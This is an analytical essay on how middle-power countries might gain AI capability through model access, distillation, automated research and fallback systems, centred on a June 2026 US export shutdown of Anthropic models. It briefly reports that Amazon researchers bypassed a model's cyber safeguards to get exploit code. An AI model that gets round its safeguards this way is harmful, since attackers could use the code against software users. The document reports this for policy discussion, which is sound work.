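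Timing is the harder problem for a government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months on security work, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found much the same for a later model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers can download a similar model. A state that relies on downloads gets no such time, because it receives each new model on the same day as its attackers.

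The state gets models that are cheaper and that nobody can withdraw. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With the cheaper models, a government could check many more of its systems for the same money. This partly makes up for their lag wherever they are good enough to find the flaw.

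### How distillation turns access into a model

Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, is the only way a customer can turn ordinary access into production capability. The weaker model improves much faster this way than by learning everything from raw text and its own trial and error, because the expensive work of finding good answers has already been done.

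On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In July, when Kimi K3 appeared, Washington had already accused Chinese developers of stealing intellectual property (DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026)). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks that month as a standard technique, which it is. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

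Sources disagree about how much using US models to train Chinese ones has narrowed the gap between the two countries' models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who called it the main reason, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has an interest in blaming theft, and the other two may have one in playing it down.

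The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at attacking software than at other work. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse many requests for attack code, so a developer who trains a model on their answers would collect few good examples. But the model would show the same weakness if its developer had done less security research of its own.

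None of the countries that rent American models has used the method to catch up, which suggests that it requires more than access. Even a team that can already train models has to choose questions that expose its model's weaknesses, discard wrong answers, and test whether the model has improved in general or only on the questions it saw. These tasks take research skills, the same ones that separated Kimi K2.5 from Apertus. Griffith and colleagues found that research gave manufacturers a similar advantage in catching up.

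South Korea and France have teams that could distil a frontier model well, but doing so openly would be risky for a country that depends on American suppliers. The developer could close the accounts that the country's hospitals and ministries use, and the American government already treats distillation as a security matter.

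## Whether AI models can replace domestic researchers

A rented AI model can help a customer design the next AI model, because it can write training code, propose experiments and interpret the results. Mitsubishi's engineers could not get this kind of help from a licensed F-15 when designing the next fighter, so the evidence from fighters, reactors and factories may understate what a country can get from access to AI.

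Manufacturers needed their own researchers partly for absorptive capacity, the ability to take in what outsiders had discovered. If a subscription to a foreign model provides something close to a researcher, a country might buy that ability along with the technology. A hospital that cannot hire anyone to fine-tune a model could have an AI model do it, and a government whose AI engineers have emigrated could have a few people supervise many automated engineers. Leicht's allied frontier project would use American coding agents similarly. This kind of help is spreading fast. By November 2026, 20,000 academics in 33 countries had joined a free ChatGPT programme that OpenAI started in July, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么?* (2026).

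### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the best test of the idea, compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from coding, it limited the models and experts to describing experiments and drawing conclusions, while Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had one Nvidia H100 chip and up to 40 hours of computing within a 120-hour limit.

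The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field first. They could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments. At least two attempted each problem, and the better attempt became the standard for the models. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed, to reach the same score

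A model that needs 20 hours to reach the score an expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, whereas it doubled every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary.

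Models have become very quick at reaching a good answer, but the quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Not adjusted for the computing used, quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

People still wrote each problem, gathered the data and built the scoring program, which took about 30 hours a problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring for four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few for a statistically significant result, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scores visible. But real research seldom comes with a scoring program, so researchers have to work out what counts as progress.

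Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality, and none contained a new idea. The experts' entries contained no new ideas either, and 72 per cent of them combined methods that others had published. The lack of new ideas matters less to a middle power than it would to Anthropic, because a follower mostly has to combine published methods.

The models were also poor at judging whether a result was real, which is a more worrying weakness for a country with few experts. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A team that trusted it could use scarce chips to build on results that were due to chance.

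Models can also do the whole job alone, at least on small problems. Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it both chose the experiments and wrote the code, and 0.84 when a separate copy wrote the code. Using one copy for both cost about half as much.

Picking a problem worth solving is harder to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for each of 92 pairs, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human colleague and 50 per cent for random guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research later succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the experts would also score low. There is no other evidence that Fable 5 is such a model.

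OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. The company announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. A country without experienced researchers would be short of people who could make these decisions.

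### Chips, terms and older tools

AI models help researchers get more from each chip they use for experiments, but they do not supply more chips, and they help every customer as well as their own developer. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as many chips for experiments as a national team. If both use Opus 5.5, both get more from each chip, and the laboratory still has a hundredfold advantage. That advantage matters somewhat less than the ratio suggests, because researchers have to see one result before choosing the next experiment, and extra chips do not shorten that sequence much. A team that is catching up also needs fewer experiments, since it already knows which methods worked.

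Another obstacle is that the supplier bans using its model's answers to build competing models, and those answers include training scripts and suggested experiments. Read literally, the ban covers a ministry that uses Claude to plan the training of a national model, although a small translation model would hardly compete with Claude. The supplier also decides what its model will work on. In the TasteVal experiments, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight problems outright.

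If the supplier cuts off access, a country that relied on the foreign model to build a replacement would lose both the model and the means to replace it. An open-weight model already running on domestic machines avoids this problem, but it is less capable at research.

Developers also use their best models before most customers can. In April 2026, Anthropic asked its employees how much AI sped up their work, and the average answer was fourfold, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company's strongest model at the time was Mythos, which it had opened to only a few outsiders. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. Even so, Anthropic's researchers had help that most foreign laboratories lacked.

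It is uncertain how much researchers lose by using an older model. On the TasteVal trend, a buyer who gets each model two months late has a research assistant about 63 per cent as efficient with chips as the developer's, and one who waits six months has an assistant a quarter as efficient. But the loss may be much smaller in practice. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing, or 40 per cent of its staff, to use current models instead of GPT-5.2, which was eleven months old at the time. If the TasteVal trend applied to all of OpenAI's research, going back to GPT-5.2 would have cut the researchers' efficiency by more than nine-tenths.

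The survey records opinions, and TasteVal covers only small, well-defined problems, so neither is a good guide alone. The survey is probably closer to the truth for whole research projects, because choosing experiments is only part of a project. If so, a country that gets its models a few months late would suffer a real but bearable loss.

### Faster research inside the leading companies

If AI speeds up AI research, it may help its developers more than anyone else. The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It studied internal performance data on released and unreleased models, looked at staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about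 twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a middle power's engineers will not see it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

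Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. The company told investors it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges from METR's report that it already has.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) make the boldest forecast, that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of the current acceleration at under 4 per cent. Their main input is an estimate, based on METR's work, that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise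 be.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development and that recent trends continue. Most of its methods extrapolate a measure of automation, and the predicted date depends on the measure. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research judgement gives mid-2027 or autumn 2027, while extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

Tadepalli thinks they moved too far. Employees' reports look inflated, because a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its models. The OpenAI survey implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, but this understates the total benefit of AI because the survey compares current models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power as they became more productive, so extra experiments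 explain much of the faster progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

Tadepalli's explanation is little more reassuring than the forecast for a country that buys access. The developer has an advantage whether AI labour or chips are driving the acceleration, because it has better models and more chips. A follower has to learn faster just to avoid falling further behind, and a buyer with older models and fewer chips would struggle to do that.

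Tadepalli's best evidence against a growing gap is that Google DeepMind, which many observers had written off, caught up in 2026, apparently without better internal models than its rivals. This suggests that a head start in automated research has not yet prevented others from catching up. But DeepMind has enormous computing resources and a large research staff, so its recovery is weak evidence that a country with neither could do the same.

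### Whether the leader could outgrow everyone else

Tom Davidson works out the extreme case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When economies all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that once AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can invest its output in making more workers, who produce more output, so bigger economies grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation

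*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. With *k* = 0.01 and one economy twice the size of the other, the gap opens slowly and then very fast:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

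The result holds only if growth accelerates in this way, which Davidson concedes most economists do not expect. The leader or its trading bloc must also produce more than half of world output, because with less, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share past half, and notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

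He is most convinced by the objection that others will copy the leader's technology. Developers sell access to their models, rivals train on the models' answers, and competitors can sometimes learn which method to try from a published graph alone. American AI would also need foreign factories and workers. It might, for example, show a German plant how to build robots, which would leave the robots in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading, most plausibly by a coalition of the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries.

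A middle power would share in that growth as long as its companies could buy the technology and had factories where it was useful. But following the AI's instructions would not teach its workers how to make such AI, so Davidson's argument is more reassuring about the country's income than about its capability.

In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter doubts that copying will help much, because people may be unable to understand machines designed by a superintelligence, and by the time they do, the design will be obsolete. Davidson answers that other countries may also have powerful AI, bought or built, to help them copy. On that view, access to strong models is decisive for followers, so a supplier that wanted to stay ahead would have a reason to withhold it.

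Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objects instead that a much larger economy does not let a country dominate others while nuclear deterrence holds. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington cannot dictate to Pyongyang. Davidson replies that a big enough technological lead might eventually defeat a nuclear deterrent. Even if Winter-Levy is right, deterrence protects nuclear-armed states from coercion but does not keep Canada or South Korea near the frontier.

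### Whether people keep the skill to check

A country that relies on automated researchers still needs people who can tell when the models are wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for cheating, such as training on data reserved for testing, but checked every flagged case by hand. People get less practice at spotting errors as the models improve.

Evidence on how scientists currently use AI is only suggestive. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million research messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat. Nearly half of the 251 participants in the accompanying survey had trouble checking the output, according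 to 智东西. The study covered only people who chose to use ChatGPT and had no comparison group working without it, so it cannot show whether their skill was rising or falling.

Researchers' judgement could plausibly decline if models run their experiments. A forum comment, *Research is exploration*, describes research judgement as a stock that people build up by running experiments and that loses value as the frontier moves. On that view, an expert who stops experimenting becomes a worse judge even without forgetting anything. A thirtyfold difference in cost gives managers a strong reason to assign routine experiments to a model, but junior researchers learn from those experiments. After a decade of saving money this way, a laboratory could have nobody experienced enough to overrule the model.

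Keeping some researchers in practice would require little spending on computing. In TasteVal, 40 hours of computing accounted for about $100 of the $9,123 cost for an expert, so a government could pay young researchers to work through dozens of such problems without a model's advice. They would learn to design a fair test and to distrust a lucky result, but not how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips, which a team can practise only on a large cluster.

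## Whether suppliers will keep access open

A government that pays researchers to practise without AI models is partly protecting itself against losing access to them. How much protection it needs depends on how likely a cut-off is, how long it would last and whether anyone can credibly promise that it will not happen. The best evidence so far comes from June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to stop supplying foreigners.

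### The nineteen-day shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, Reuters reported. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to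 comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The programmer Willison (2026), who was monitoring his access with a script, lost it at 9:59 p.m.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. However, some of the officials involved also later thought the Amazon report was misleading, according to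 New York Times coverage cited by the law professor Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July, when it returned worldwide a day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

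Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised American officials earlier access to its strongest models for testing, and computing power for their research.

### What users abroad lost

*America Switched Off My AI* (2026) describes a paying customer in South Africa who had used Fable 5 earlier that week and found on 13 June that it was unavailable. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Fortune, 16 June 2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of a task.

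Most of these users lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for many organisations to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. A customer could switch to the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 by changing the model name in its software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check first whether any cloud service was still sending requests to the banned models. There are no reliable figures on how quickly users abroad switched, but individuals could have done it in minutes, and large companies with compliance departments probably took longer.

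Security teams lost more, because nothing else on sale matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting access for allies and foreign AI safety institutes also harms the United States, which would need their evidence and cooperation in a cross-border crisis.

### What lawyers found new

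American export law has long covered machines, software and technical information. The law firm Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also never treated using a program over the internet as an export, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that this was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power.

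The letter's worldwide reach was also unprecedented. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in a short list of countries, but used it to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the department's most likely defence, which is that customers can distil a model, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code counts as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. Distillation similarly takes laborious work to extract something the supplier did not hand over. Rozenshtein (2026) is less dismissive in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thinks the department could plausibly control particular dangerous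 answers, such as attack code, but would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak before banning all foreign use.

An American company with employees in Canada sued over the controls on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew them a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Their legality matters less to a foreign ministry than the timing, because the order took effect within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

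### Which kinds of access would have survived

| Form of access | The day after such an order | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Lost | Only with American permission |
| Foreign-run data centre on national soil | Lost, because the operator must obey | Only with American permission |
| Licensed closed weights on domestic machines | Probably still working, if the supplier cannot reach the machines | Only with American permission |
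| Downloaded open weights | Still working | Yes, if the developer keeps publishing them |

Amazon's cloud service withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users in all regions, ActuIA reported, so even customers whose requests stayed in Europe lost access.

Licensed weights offer the best technical protection against losing access to a closed model, but Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. The US government could therefore stop the next delivery with a much stronger legal basis than it had in June. An order worded like Lutnick's would also cover transfers within a country, so a defence ministry might need an American licence to pass its copy to the health ministry.

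Open weights are largely exempt from such an order because American export rules do not cover software that is already widely available. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 Washington had dropped most of the restrictions.

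### An accident or a chokepoint

Christakis argues that the June order singled out foreigners because export control was the only tool available, not because officials were targeting allies. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad and exempt informational materials, the Defense Production Act serves mainly to direct production, and no agency can recall AI software the way regulators recall a drug. U.S. officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and seemed content that Americans lost it too.

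Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that a government wanting to coerce its allies has less damaging ways to do it than ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop selling. The US administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China because it feared losing the market to Huawei. On this reading, cut-offs will be rare and short, and a customer with several suppliers can withstand them.

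The opposite reading draws on *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, which observes that many global networks, such as financial messaging, run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut rivals off (the chokepoint effect) or watch the traffic that passes through it (the panopticon effect). In 2012, for example, the payments network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to AI, where the hub is a handful of companies. The panopticon effect could matter too, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, and American investigators could presumably demand some of it. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, compares Washington's position to China's hold on magnets and Iran's on the Strait of Hormuz.

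Farrell and Newman also point out that, besides controlling a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In June the government improvised this authority, which supports Christakis. But the weak legal basis did not delay the shutdown, and Anthropic obeyed an order it publicly called a mistake.

Christakis's account also fits the first two weeks better than what came next. When Washington began to reopen access on 26 June, American organisations got Mythos 5 first. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. For the last days of June, a typical foreign customer could not use the newest model of either company. Having several suppliers protects a customer against an order to one of them, but much less if the same government can restrict all of them.

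The two readings are less opposed than they sound, since one concerns how often cut-offs happen and the other whether anyone can rule them out. A cautious government can treat a fallback system as insurance. If the system costs *C* a year and would save the country *L* in a serious cut-off, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of such a cut-off is greater than *C*/*L*. For a system that costs $50 million a year and would save $1 billion, the threshold is 5 per cent, or one cut-off every twenty years on average.

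Nobody knows how likely a cut-off is. There was one in the roughly three and a half years between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. Even at a risk of only 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in that time would have been about one in six, so a single cut-off is weak evidence of the yearly risk. The June shutdown cost most countries far less than $1 billion, so the case for a fallback depends on how likely a much longer cut-off is, beginning after hospitals and tax offices have come to rely on the model.

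### Europe's answer to GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American network of navigation satellites, is the closest precedent. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It ended this practice in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. As in June 2026, the restriction on accuracy applied to American civilians too, and the motive was security, not a dispute with Europe.

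European ministers approved Galileo, Europe's own satellite navigation system, in 2002. They planned to have it working by 2008, but the first services began in December 2016. By 2020 it had cost about €10 billion. Russia revived its own system and China built another. During this period, the United States never switched off the civilian GPS signal for Europe.

The optimists were right about what the supplier would do, but Europe paid for an alternative anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a warning to Washington that assurances are never fully credible, even between allies. They think the problem is worse for AI because the companies that own the models also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

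Galileo has served more as a backup for everyone than as a way to make Europe independent of GPS. Modern phones use several satellite navigation systems at once, so most users noticed nothing when Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019. This is good evidence for using several suppliers, provided they answer to different governments.

Galileo is a much less encouraging precedent for a European frontier AI project. Leicht estimates that an allied AI project would cost $500 billion, more than forty times what Galileo cost. Navigation technology also changes slowly, so Galileo was still useful when it arrived eight years late, whereas a frontier AI model would not be. A stored open-weight model would be a closer equivalent of Galileo.

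### American release rules since June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the government has not disclaimed the power it used. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

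The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies saw what happened to Anthropic. Its main example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back on 26 June at the government's request and released broadly only after officials reportedly approved it on 8 July. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies got early access to the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The denial and the evidence may both be accurate in a narrow sense, since a government that has just shut down a competitor's product can get companies to comply with a request without a formal approval process.

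Foreign buyers do not know whether they will keep access. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that it was unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the government block dangerous models under defined procedures, but none had passed by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

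Ordinary customers abroad have kept getting new models since July. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The framework also leaves open models alone, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August. The emerging pattern is that suppliers sell most models freely and restrict access to the few that matter most for security, which is more worrying for a cyber defence agency than for a tax office.

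### What would make a guarantee credible

The simplest proposal is for the United States to promise its allies access. The European Union's most senior digital official made guaranteed access to chips and models his main request when the EU joined Pax Silica in late June. Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to build AI supply chains without China. According to Reiners, he did not get even an informal assurance. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies also discussed a scheme for trusted partners that month, but American controls have since tightened.

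Even a signed promise would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which Lutnick's letter invoked. A promise would be more useful if it limited that exception, for example by requiring officials to consult the ally first, give a minimum period of notice and leave the previous model running. A law passed by Congress would be harder to abandon than an executive decision. The 2025 diffusion rule, for example, gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, and the next administration scrapped it within four months. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. Its focus is American politics, but foreign customers would benefit too.

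Better procedures would do most to prevent accidents. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks remedies proportionate to the problem. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a way to score each method of defeating a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much capability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would have scored low on added capability because many other models could do the same. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, but only if the government had trusted someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

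Under a more ambitious idea, *assured access*, the United States would guarantee a country frontier models for a limited set of demanding uses in return for safety and security commitments. The workshop behind Stanford FSI's memo, held five days after the order, identified several obstacles. Many governments do not regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner. A country also needs something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and many countries have nothing comparable. Governments that worry more about jobs and foreign domination care little about commitments on catastrophic risks. An assured-access deal would be most believable where ending it would deprive the United States of help it uses every week, such as an ally's testing institute finding flaws in American models before their release.

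Mutual dependence is the remedy that relies least on trust. If American chipmakers need Dutch machines and American laboratories need Gulf electricity, cutting off those countries would hurt American companies too. Europe seems to have kept this option. Reiners reports that France dropped its objection to Pax Silica after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, which leaves Europe in control of exports of ASML's machines. But Stanford FSI warns that leverage may work only once, because a supplier that has been threatened will look for alternatives. A threat to withhold ASML's machines would probably work for longer than most because they are so hard to replace, but it would also invite retaliation.

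Leverage does little against an accidental cut-off like the one in June. A physical safeguard covers both accidents and deliberate cut-offs. In 2007, with Galileo under way, the United States decided to build its next generation of GPS satellites without the feature that degraded the civilian signal, which was more convincing than a promise not to use it. The nearest equivalent in AI is to keep licensed model weights on secure machines in an allied country. American officials would worry about theft, but in a dispute the ally would start with a working model that was a few months old, and negotiators would have time to settle it before the lag became serious.

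## What this means for AI exports and compute controls

Model weights that an ally holds on its own machines keep working after the supplier cuts off access. Few other AI exports leave the buyer with as much lasting capability, and exporters see this as both a danger and a selling point. The weights may help the buyer become a competitor, but a buyer that can keep nothing has a reason to look for another supplier.

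### What a buyer keeps when the relationship ends

| Export | What the buyer still has | How long it is useful | Capability it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | The machines, and any open model that runs on them | Several years, with a shrinking share of world compute | Use; production if the country has a training team |
| Rented compute | Models that its own staff trained, and their experience | Until the models and skills go out of date | Production, while the rental lasts |
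| Access to a closed model | Saved answers, and software built around the model | Until the buyer finds a substitute model | Use |
| Released weights | A complete copy | Indefinitely, at the level of the day it came out | Use and adaptation |

A country can learn more by training a model on rented compute than by hosting a far larger data centre. The Abu Dhabi institute that trained Falcon-180B rented its chips from Amazon, but it kept the model, and its engineers gained experience in training one. The much larger Stargate UAE data centre will give Emirati engineers little of that experience.

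Whether an export creates a rival or a customer depends on what the buyer lacks. Subscriptions to a foreign model mostly create customers, and heavy users such as Singapore show no sign of becoming competitors through access alone. The exception is a buyer that already has a team able to distil the model, so an exporter worried about rivals does not have to ration every subscription. Chips strengthen a rival that has such a team but is short of computing power, as China is. In a country without a team, they create a customer that can run other people's models. Teaching does the most to build a rival, as happened when the American reactor designer Combustion Engineering taught South Korean engineers.

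On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to license up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres there. QAI's share is about 65 times the number SK Telecom used for South Korea's A.X K1, so a shortage of chips will not stop QAI from training a national model, though a shortage of people who have trained one before might.

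American companies get most of the chips in these deals. Qatar's own company gets a third, and the original Emirati deal gave G42 a fifth. These terms suit an exporter that wants customers. An importer that hopes to build models should therefore bargain harder over its own companies' share than over the total number of chips.

### From country caps to export packages

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set out how much American AI technology each country could buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that it was meant to encourage AI development in friendly countries and give businesses abroad a reason to adopt American standards. It sorted countries into three tiers:

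- The United States and eighteen close allies faced few limits.
- Most other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, faced a cap. Each could import chips equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could import practically none.

The framework also put a new control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025).

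At full rated speed, 50,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in about twelve days. A country in the middle tier could have trained one model at that threshold by putting every chip it was allowed to import into a single cluster, but it could not have kept up with the frontier. Leicht's allied frontier project would need some 3 million chips of a faster generation. Approved American cloud companies could have built there beyond the cap, so these countries could have had plenty of AI to use while their own developers ran short of chips.

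The AI Diffusion Framework never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, formally removed the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

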